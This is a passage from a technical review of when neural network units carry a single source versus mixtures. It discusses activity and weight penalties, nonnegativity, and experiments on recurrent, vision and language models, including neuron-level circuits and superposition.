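where $V_A$ is the variance of the unit's activity across trials of task A. They counted a unit as specialized if the score was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that its variance was more than three times as large in one task as in the other.

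The main comparison used two tasks with no shared computation: "Anti", in which the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and "DM1", in which it must report the stronger of two stimuli. The table gives the share of specialized units and the double dissociation index, which is positive only if removing each task's part of the activity harms that task more than the other.

| | Softplus | Tanh |
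|---|---|---|
| Specialized units | 74% | 30% |
| Index for individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Index after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Index after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, searching for a better assignment of units to tasks raised the unit-level index only to 0.08. The two tasks are therefore separable in that network, but along directions that combine multiple units, as Driscoll and colleagues had proposed.

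These figures describe one pair of tasks, but Saha and colleagues also compared DM1 with two variants of it. One adds a delay between the stimuli, and in the other the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. For both pairs the index stayed at about 0.05 or below, with either activation function and even with the most favourable linear map. So the networks shared activity between tasks that needed the same computation, rather than giving every task its own units.

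The contrast between softplus and tanh fits the theory's emphasis on nonnegativity, but the theory's energy argument cannot explain the clusters. Without a penalty on activity, a large offset is not penalized either, and with a large offset, nonnegativity does not penalize any rotation. The noise does not supply the missing penalty, because its variance does not grow with activity. Tanh differs from softplus in shape as well as sign, because it levels off at both ends. Comparing tanh with $1+\tanh$, the control described earlier, would separate the effect of sign from that of shape, but Saha and colleagues compared only softplus and tanh.

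### Why a task-specific unit is not a single-source unit

Suppose the sources are the current task and the stimulus direction. If a unit has a score near 1, its activity varies from trial to trial in task A but hardly varies in task B. Since trials within a task differ mainly in their stimuli, the unit's activity depends on both the stimulus and the task, so the unit is mixed.

Fractional task variance cannot detect a unit that carries only the identity of the task, which is the one kind of task unit that would count as single-source. Such a unit's activity would be constant within each task, so its variances for A and B would both be zero apart from noise, and the score would be meaningless.

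The tasks also require mixed units. In the Go task, the network must respond in the direction of the stimulus, and in the Anti task, it must respond in the opposite direction. Switching from Go to Anti must therefore move the response from north to south for a north stimulus, and from south to north for a south stimulus. With a linear readout, units that carry only the task would change the output in the same way for both stimuli, and units that carry only the stimulus would not change it.

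If the sources are instead defined more narrowly, with "direction in Anti" and "strength difference in DM1" as separate variables, each task-specific unit might depend on only one of them. But the network performs one task at a time, so these variables behave like categories, with exactly one present on each trial. The theorems about independent sources do not cover such variables.

### The theorem for categories

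For categories, the separate theorem mentioned earlier applies instead. In Whittington and colleagues' proof, a one-hot vector $c$ marks which of $n$ equally common categories is present. The activity is $z = Mc$, so column $m_i$ of $M$ is the activity pattern for category $i$. A readout $W$ with fixed squared size $K$ and no constant term must recover a target vector for each category. The targets are perpendicular, have length $d$, and form the columns of a matrix $C$.

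The activity cost is the average squared length of the patterns, $\|M\|^2/n$. Exact recovery requires $WM = C$, and the smallest readout that achieves this has squared size $d^2\|M^+\|^2$, where $M^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $M$. Since $\|M^+\|^2$ is at least $n^2/\|M\|^2$, the activity cost has a lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = \frac{\|M\|^2}{n} \;\geq\; \frac{n d^2}{K}.$$

A code reaches the bound only if its patterns are perpendicular and equally long. No term in the dot product of two nonnegative patterns is negative, so the dot product is zero only if no unit is active in both. The optimal code therefore uses each unit for at most one category.

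For example, with two categories, $d=1$ and $K=2$, the activity cost is 1 if each category has its own unit with an activity of 1. If the patterns are instead proportional to $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, they share the middle unit and the angle between them is 60 degrees. This makes them harder to separate, so the activity cost rises to $4/3$ if the readout size stays the same.

This theorem, unlike those for continuous sources, does not involve offsets. Sharing a unit between two categories need not by itself increase the activity, because the categories never occur together, but the limit on the readout means that overlapping patterns require more activity.

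This makes the theorem's conditions easier to meet in ordinary networks. If the category enters a ReLU layer as a one-hot input, as the task cue does above, and the layer has no biases, each activity pattern is one rectified column of the incoming weight matrix. At the optimum, the squared norm of the incoming weights equals $\|M\|^2$, which is $n$ times the activity cost. Weight decay on the incoming and outgoing weights would therefore favour one category per unit without any activity penalty. This calculation leaves out recurrence and everything that happens within a task, so it is only suggestive for the networks above.

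Those networks had no listed weight penalty either, but noise may have had a similar effect. Whittington and colleagues point out that noise in the activity makes a network confuse categories more often when their patterns lie close together. Training with noise could therefore push the patterns apart, and with softplus the patterns can become perpendicular only by using different units. This would fit Qian and colleagues' finding that constant noise does not separate continuous inputs. The explanation remains a guess, since neither Saha and colleagues nor Whittington and colleagues tested it.

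Whittington and colleagues cite the category theorem as a possible reason why animals trained on several tasks use different neurons for each. Task clusters are compatible with that explanation but do not favour it over sparsity, because a penalty on absolute activity also separated the categories in the autoencoder described earlier.

### Judging motion or colour

The networks that judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus come closer to a test with independent sources. Saha and colleagues drew the strength of each signal independently from the same seven values, so every combination occurred. Each of the ten networks had 256 tanh units and, again, no listed penalty on activity or weights.

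Neither individual units nor rotations separated the two judgments. The index stayed near zero for block sizes from 2 to 50 dimensions per judgment. A general linear map reached an index of 0.28 with 15 dimensions per block. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy on motion by about 39 percent and accuracy on colour by less than 4 percent, while removing the colour block mainly lowered accuracy on colour. These networks were therefore less modular than the tanh network trained on 11 tasks, in which a rotation was enough to separate Anti from DM1.

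The theory does not predict single-source units here, because the units can be negative and their activity is not penalised. But the result only weakly supports the theory, because this task also requires mixed units. When the two signals disagree, switching the cue from motion to colour must reverse the answer, from right to left on some trials and from left to right on others. As with Go and Anti, a linear readout of single-source units cannot do both. Adding ReLU and an activity penalty would not remove this requirement, although it might still separate the units that carry motion from those that carry colour before the network makes its choice.

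### Two frequencies in a linear network

Dorrell and colleagues tested the theory more directly by training networks to output two waves, $\cos(\omega_1 t)$ and $\cos(\omega_2 t)$. The simplest version is linear:

$$z(t+\Delta t) = W_{\text{rec}}z(t) + b_{\text{rec}}, \qquad z(t) \geq 0,$$

with an affine readout and penalties on the squared activity, the recurrent weights and the readout weights.

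A linear network that runs without input can sustain only constant activity and waves of fixed frequency. Each frequency needs two dimensions, one for its cosine and one for its sine. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the squared size of the recurrent weights is at least 2 per frequency, and that the network reaches this minimum when the directions for all the cosines and sines are perpendicular. A strong weight penalty therefore stops the network from adding frequencies that the task does not need. Whether the two frequencies share units depends on the offsets and, as in the feedforward case, not on the weight penalty.

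Consider a mixed unit that carries $\cos t + \delta\cos(\omega t+\varphi)$ plus an offset $b$, where $\omega$ is the ratio of the faster frequency to the slower one. Two separate units would need offsets of 1 and $|\delta|$. The mixed unit is therefore cheaper if some choice of $\delta$ and $\varphi$ gives

$$b^2 < 1+\delta^2.$$

If the faster wave has twice the frequency, it peaks whenever the slower wave is at its lowest point, so adding a little of it raises that lowest point. With $\delta = 1/4$ and $\varphi=0$, the minimum of the sum is $-3/4$, so the squared offset is 0.56, compared with 1.06 for separate units. The same works for every even multiple, with a smaller $\delta$ for higher ones. For odd multiples, both waves reach their lowest points together, so the unit must subtract the faster one. (The signs and phases here replace those in the paper's appendix, which do not work for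 this step. The conclusion is the same.) Frequencies in a whole-number ratio, called harmonics, should therefore share units.

If the ratio of the two waves' frequencies is irrational, their phases eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination. The mixed unit then needs an offset of $1+|\delta|$, and separate units are more efficient.

When the ratio of the two waves' frequencies is a fraction such as $3/2$, the waves repeat a fixed joint pattern, so most combinations of their values never occur. But the slower wave reaches its lowest point at two phases of the faster wave, half a cycle apart. Mixing a little of the faster wave into the unit therefore has no benefit, because it either raises one low point and lowers the other or leaves both unchanged. Dorrell and colleagues prove that separate units are optimal for such fractions when $\varphi=0$, and they rely on simulations for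 other phases.

Statistical dependence alone does not determine the prediction. Two waves with a frequency ratio of $3/2$ should separate despite being strongly dependent, because their joint range comes close enough to the relevant corners.

Dorrell and colleagues checked this with networks of 16 units, an activity penalty of 0.5 and a weight penalty of 0.02. Units separated when the frequency ratio was irrational or non-harmonic, and mixed when it was harmonic. All the harmonic pairs were exact doublings, so the simulations did not test higher multiples. The proof also assumes that the task runs forever. In a task of limited length, a ratio close to a whole number should have the same effect as an exact one, because the waves do not have time to drift apart.

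The result may also explain why grid cells come in groups with different lattice spacings. According to Dorrell and colleagues, the best code for position contains several frequencies that are not harmonics of each other, so different cells should carry different frequencies.

### Two frequencies in a ReLU network

In the nonlinear version, the network received pulses at two frequencies and had to output waves at their sum and difference. This requires multiplying signals, which a linear network cannot do. The units were ReLUs, the activity penalty was again 0.5 and the weight penalty was 0.01. Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern as before, and it depended on the ratio between the two output frequencies.

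The harmonic result is harder to interpret here than in the linear network because of how mixing was measured. The score is based on the strength of each output frequency in a unit's activity, and specifically on the share that belongs to the stronger one. But a rectified cosine contains its own double frequency, at about 42 percent of the strength of the original. If the faster source has double the frequency of the slower one, a unit that copies only the slower wave and cuts off its negative half scores 0.40, where 1 means perfectly selective. Some of the apparent mixing could therefore come from single-source units that rectify.

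The units plausibly did rectify. In the earlier one-layer comparison, with a sine-wave source, ON-OFF pairs have a lower total penalty than an affine unit when the activity penalty is more than six times the weight penalty. Here the activity penalty was 50 times the weight penalty. That threshold is only a rough guide for a recurrent network, but plotting each unit's activity against the phase of each wave would show whether the units rectified.

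A ReLU network could also compute the doubled frequency from the slower wave, because the slower wave's phase determines the faster one's. It would then need to track only one variable. A linear network cannot do this, so the linear experiment is the better test of the offset argument. These objections apply less to the separation at non-harmonic ratios, because the extra frequencies that rectification creates usually differ from both targets.

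### Students of nonlinear teachers

Pure waves are an unusual kind of source, so Dorrell and colleagues also trained student networks to imitate teacher networks. Each teacher had two tanh units, whose activities served as the sources, and its outputs were an orthogonal mixture of the two. Each student had 64 ReLU units and had to reproduce those outputs, with penalties of 0.1 on both squared activity and squared weights.

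To control the sources, they chose a joint distribution for the teacher's two units and drew samples from it. For each time step, they searched for the input that would move the teacher to a sampled state. They matched the samples to the states the teachers were about to reach anyway, so that the inputs could stay small and the teacher's own dynamics would still influence its states.

Student networks stayed modular when the sources became correlated, as long as the sources' extreme values still occurred in every combination. They became mixed when some of these combinations were missing. Making the combinations rarer without removing them had the same effect more slowly, as one would expect of a network that tolerates small errors.

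The modular students are not strong evidence by themselves. Tanh acts on each of the teacher's units separately, so the teacher's dynamics already favor the axes of its two units. A student might adopt those axes because they make the dynamics easier to reproduce. The comparison between distributions is more informative. All the teachers used the same tanh nonlinearity, so tanh cannot easily explain why removing corners produced more mixing than adding correlations did.

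### Position, objects and rewards

Models of navigation provide the remaining evidence. Whittington and colleagues built one on a grid of 16 by 16 locations with up to eight objects. For every location $x$, the model needed an activity pattern $z(x)$ from which a linear readout could predict the location, the presence of an object and the best direction towards the nearest object. The model did not run step by step. Instead, the loss penalized violations of the rule

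$$z(x) = \phi\big(W_a\,z(x-d_a)\big),$$

where $d_a$ is the displacement that action $a$ produces. This is the condition that a recurrent network would have to satisfy to keep track of its position as it moves. The loss also included the penalties on activity and weights.

When the objects changed places between worlds, the units of the ReLU model formed two populations. Some kept the same spatial pattern wherever the objects were, and many of these resembled grid cells. Others responded at particular displacements from an object and were silent in worlds without objects. Without ReLU, the units formed a single population with irregular patterns. This is evidence that nonnegativity helps produce single-source units in recurrent networks, though replacing ReLU with a linear function also removed the nonlinearity. Whittington and colleagues do not report a version of this model that kept ReLU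 and dropped the activity cost.

When the objects stayed in the same places throughout training, the grid-like patterns shifted towards them, so that units reflected both space and objects. Whittington and colleagues compared this with two rodent experiments from 2019. Boccara and colleagues found that grid cells warped towards rewarded locations, while Butler and colleagues found that the cells remained purely spatial.

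Independence cannot fully explain that difference, because reward and position were correlated in both experiments. Dorrell and colleagues argue that range can explain it. Butler and colleagues let the animals forage for randomly placed rewards some of the time, so every combination of position and displacement from the reward could occur. Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward locations fixed each day, which ruled out many combinations.

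Dorrell and colleagues tested this with a linear recurrent network that had nonnegative activity and was trained with penalties on its activity and weights. An agent moved around a 3-by-3 grid that wrapped around at the edges. At the start of each trial, the network received the location of the reward relative to the agent. After that it received only the agent's moves, and it had to output the agent's position and the agent's displacement from the reward.

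In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, which allowed all 81 combinations of position and displacement. In others it was in one of two fixed places, which allowed only 18. Units responded to both variables when every room had fixed rewards. If some rooms had random rewards, separate units responded to position and displacement, even though the two variables were still correlated.

This experiment is close to the theory's assumptions, because the network is linear and has both penalties. It shows that the range condition also applies to variables that a network must update over time and to sources that need more than one dimension. It does not show what happens without the penalties, which Dorrell and colleagues imposed in all their recurrent networks. The networks for which Saha and colleagues list no penalties do not show this either, because their tasks require mixed units. Retraining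 the position-and-reward network with nonnegative units but no activity penalty would test whether that penalty is necessary in recurrent networks, as it was in the one-layer network of Whittington and colleagues.

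## Single-source units in transformers and large vision models

The experiments so far used sources that the researchers chose. Large models learn from natural text and images, whose sources nobody can list in full, so researchers can rarely show that a unit in these models depends on a single source. Most studies measure something easier, such as whether people can describe what activates a unit or whether a few units are enough to produce a behaviour.

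These measures can all give a positive result for a mixed unit. Suppose a unit is strongly active for French text and weakly active for legal text. The examples that activate it most are all French, and its activation predicts the language of a text well, but it depends on two sources.

| What researchers measure | What a positive result shows | Why the units could still be mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate a unit most | Strong activity has a recognizable cause | Weaker activity may depend on other sources |
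| Correlation with a labelled feature, compared with a rotated copy | The unit tracks the feature better than random directions do | It may track other features too |
| Match with a unit in another network | Both networks learned similar axes | They may have learned the same mixture |
| Number of units needed for a behaviour | A few units are enough | The same units may serve other behaviours |
| Separation of two properties by groups of units | Each property has its own group | A unit may mix several sources within its group |

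### Content and style in vision models

Saha and colleagues asked whether vision models separate an image's content (its objects and layout) from its style (its textures and colours). They repainted 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles to make 640,000 training images. They made 10,000 test images from every combination of another 100 photographs and 100 styles.

They recorded each model's penultimate layer, averaged over image positions, and used a matrix to divide the activity into a content block, a style block and a remainder. As in their recurrent experiments, the matrix was a reordering, a rotation or a general invertible map. Training it brought images with the same content close together in the content block, and images with the same style close together in the style block.

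The test was retrieval. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour in each block. If the content block finds an image with the same content with frequency $p$, and the style block does so with frequency $q$, the content score is

$$\frac{p-q}{p}.$$

A score of 0 means both blocks carry content equally well, and 1 means the style block never finds the right content. The style score works the same way with the blocks swapped.

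| Model | Score | Units reordered | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | content | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Swin-Base | style | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | content | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | style | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| DINO ViT-Small | content | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| DINO ViT-Small | style | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

In Swin-Base, an image transformer, reordering the units barely separated style from content. Rotation separated them partly, and a general map did so more clearly. The separation was still incomplete, because with the general map the style block found the right content 69 percent as often as the content block did. The contrast was larger over the 99 nearest neighbours, where the content block found 5.3 times as many images with matching content as the style block. With reordering alone, the ratio was 1.02.

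As in the recurrent networks, the flexibility of the matrix does not explain the separation. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels before training the matrix, the scores fell to around zero. But some of the general maps stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, so the rotation results are easier to interpret.

The ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, were the main exception. Even a general map hardly separated content from style in them. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether the units line up with the two properties, because the method found no set of directions that lined up with them either.

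The same experiment roughly tests the effect of nonnegativity. ResNets and VGGs, an older convolutional family, apply a ReLU to their convolutional features, so their averaged activity was presumably nonnegative. In three of the four VGGs, reordering the units gave a style score of about 0.5 but a negative content score, meaning that the style block was better at finding content than the content block. DINO ViT-Small, a transformer whose final features can be negative, had a similar style score and a slightly positive content score. Nonnegative features without an activity cost therefore gave no clear advantage, as the theory would suggest. However, this is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

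### Syntax and semantics in language models

In language models, Saha and colleagues tried to separate a sentence's grammatical structure from its meaning. They trained the matrix on 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence that had the same structure but a different meaning. For example, a sentence about whales breathing through blowholes shares its structure with one about dolphins navigating through echoes. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the sentences with matching structure.

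The test used 627 other sentences. The meaning score measured whether each block ranked one paraphrase of a sentence above all 70 sentences with the same structure. The syntax score measured whether each block ranked one sentence with the same structure above all 70 paraphrases. The test averaged the penultimate layer's activity over all the words in a sentence.

| Model | Score | Units reordered | Rotation | General linear map |
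|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-160M | semantics | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-410M | syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-410M | semantics | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL | semantics | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Rotation made a large difference in all three models, so they have some subspace modularity. The syntax result is more striking because sentences with the same structure share few words, whereas paraphrases often repeat words, so a block could match them partly by vocabulary.

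If every unit carried one source, and every source belonged to either syntax or semantics, reordering the units would have been enough to separate the two. The low scores are therefore evidence against a modular code in these layers, but not conclusive evidence. The search for a good ordering uses a smooth approximation, which it rounds to an actual ordering at the end, so it could miss a good one. Some sources may also affect both syntax and semantics. A noun's number, for example, changes both the form of the verb and what the sentence describes.

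None of this contradicts the theory, because the penultimate layer of a transformer does not meet its conditions. Saha and colleagues ablated the blocks in the recurrent networks but not in these models, so it remains open whether these models use the separated directions independently. They name behavioural tests as a next step.

### Do units carry more than random directions?

A unit can mix sources and still be more informative than a random direction. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for this by comparing axes between systems. They found axes that were consistent across convolutional vision networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between those networks and brains.

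Consistent axes across networks rule out the possibility that each network's rotation is random. Khosla and colleagues also report that these axes allow fewer neurons to be active and reduce the wiring needed downstream. These efficiency gains resemble those in the theory, but they do not show that training produced the axes because they are efficient.

Other explanations do not involve energy. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* proposes that privileged axes improve performance when a network has nonlinear activation functions, which break the symmetry between rotations. The paper tests this by training image classifiers with a reward or penalty for aligning with another network's axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that hard tasks have so few good solutions that networks that learn them end up with the same individual units. Either account could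 explain consistent axes even if every unit were mixed.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* applied the same approach to the residual streams of 12 language models. For each of several linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, it picked the unit that correlated most strongly with the feature and then measured the correlation on new examples. It repeated this after random rotations and after a rotation trained to maximize the match.

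The original axes did slightly better than the random ones. The average gain in correlation ranged from 0.018 for grammar to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word evokes each of the senses. The trained rotation did much better than either. In every model, a linear readout of the features also relied on fewer units in the original basis than in rotated ones.

Most of the advantage seems to come from training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the gain from using the original axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significantly above zero, and 0.014 after training. The paper suggests that some coordinates of the residual stream inherit their tuning from the MLP units that write to them.

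According to the same paper, the original axes of convolutional vision networks come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models do. The paper suggests that language may require more reuse of the same units. Nonnegativity could also explain the difference, because convolutional networks commonly use ReLU, whereas the residual stream can be negative. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because the data, the architecture and the part of the network all differ.

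### Circuits traced through MLP units

The hidden units of the MLP are a better place to look, because the activation function acts on each one separately. *Partially canonical axes* reviews earlier searches that found individual neurons that track sentiment, grammatical number or a particular language. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes more recent work that found small sets of neurons for arithmetic, some of which detect whether a number falls in a certain range. Arithmetic is a promising case because the numbers in a sum are known variables. A neuron that detects whether one of those numbers is in a certain range could be a single-source unit, whereas a neuron that does the same for the answer depends on both numbers.

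The most systematic evidence comes from studies of *circuits*, sets of units that together produce a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is".

They scored each unit by its estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then set every other unit of the same type to its average activity and measured how much of the preference remained. They did this separately for the MLPs' hidden units and for the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs, which the model adds to the residual stream.

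Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With a better estimate of each unit's effect, about 200 hidden units preserved nearly all of the preference. The model has about 459,000 hidden MLP units, but the 200 counts a unit separately at each word position. These circuits were comparable to those built from the features of *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a larger set of rarely active features.

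This is good evidence that the axes of the hidden layer matter, but the hidden activity and the output differ by more than a rotation. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP also compresses 14,336 hidden units into 4,096 output coordinates. A closer test of the theory would repeat the search on a randomly rotated copy of the hidden activity, which would isolate the effect of the axes.

A small circuit does not consist of single-source units either. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, each with a description written by another language model. They chose 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

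Changing the activity of a group usually had the expected effect. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Only the "state" group failed to change the model's top answer. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

That neuron is described as responding to the word "is" in references to state capitals. If the word and the topic are separate sources, the neuron is mixed, but if the source is whether a capital comes next, it may be single-source. Without a list of sources, the neuron can be counted as either. Other descriptions suggest broader tuning. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

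The theory cannot explain what these neurons encode, because Llama 3.1 uses SwiGLU, whose hidden units can be negative, so the nonnegativity argument does not apply. Arora and colleagues label each neuron with a plus or a minus, presumably because its positive and negative activity can have different meanings. Their experiments on two Gemma 2 models, which use GeGLU, supported the same conclusions. Meaningful axes therefore do not require nonnegativity. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a layer hold more features while keeping its activity sparse, but they did not test this by comparing activation functions.

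### Sparse weights as a different constraint

Researchers can also encourage simpler units by limiting connections instead of activity. Arora and colleagues cite *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI trained models directly for sparse circuits. In a weight-sparse network, most weights are zero, so each unit connects to few others.

Rotating a code usually increases the number of nonzero weights but not the theory's weight cost. Limiting that number therefore favours some axes over others, even without nonnegativity or an activity cost. The layer's inputs and outputs determine whether the favoured axes are those of the sources.

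For a linear layer with two sources and two units, the table counts the nonzero weights into and out of the units, leaving out biases.

| Inputs | Outputs | Single-source units | Cheapest code with a mixed unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | Separate sources | 4 | 6 |
| Mixtures | Separate sources | 6 | 6 |
| Mixtures | Different mixtures | 8 | 6 |

In the last row, the code with the lowest penalty copies the inputs and does all the remixing in the readout. Separating the sources first would take four input weights and four readout weights. This may be why penalizing the absolute size of the weights did not produce single-source units in the ablation by Whittington and colleagues, where both the inputs and the targets were random mixtures.

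A transformer has many layers, so separating two variables in one layer may reduce the total number of connections, because every later layer that uses only one of them needs fewer. Interpretable units in a weight-sparse transformer would then be real, but they would support a theory about the number of connections rather than the one about energy.

### More features than units

The range theorem assumes more units than sources, but a language model may not meet this condition. Natural text varies in topic, grammar and tone, and in the people, places and facts it mentions. Work on language models usually calls such variables *features*. If features outnumber units, a modular code has to leave some features out. A network can instead store them in *superposition*, giving each feature a direction of activity that overlaps with the directions of others. Superposition makes many units mixed,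 even if separate units would be best in a wider layer. Mixed units in a language model therefore do not refute the theory, because it does not cover layers with too few units.

The smallest example has two features and one unit. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A single-source unit can carry the first feature, but the network then has to guess the second, with a mean squared error of $p(1-p)$. A mixed unit can carry the difference $s_1-s_2$, from which a rectified readout recovers both features as

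$$\max(0,\,s_1-s_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\,s_2-s_1).$$

The mixed unit fails only when both features are present, so its mean squared error is $2p^2$. It is more accurate than the single-source unit whenever $p$ is below $1/3$. With $p = 0.05$, its error is 0.005, compared with the single-source unit's 0.0475.

The advantage depends on the nonlinear readout. With a linear readout, the best error is $p(1-p)$ for either unit, so a penalty on activity would favour the single-source unit. Transformers can use nonlinear readouts because later layers apply activation functions to the outputs of earlier layers.

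An activity penalty would also discourage superposition in a ReLU layer. To stay nonnegative, the mixed unit needs an offset of 1 on every input, which raises its mean squared activity to about 1.1 when $p=0.05$, compared with 0.05 for the single-source unit. A strong enough penalty would lead the network to drop the second feature rather than superpose it. A gated unit needs no offset, so it can carry the difference with a mean squared activity of about 0.1.
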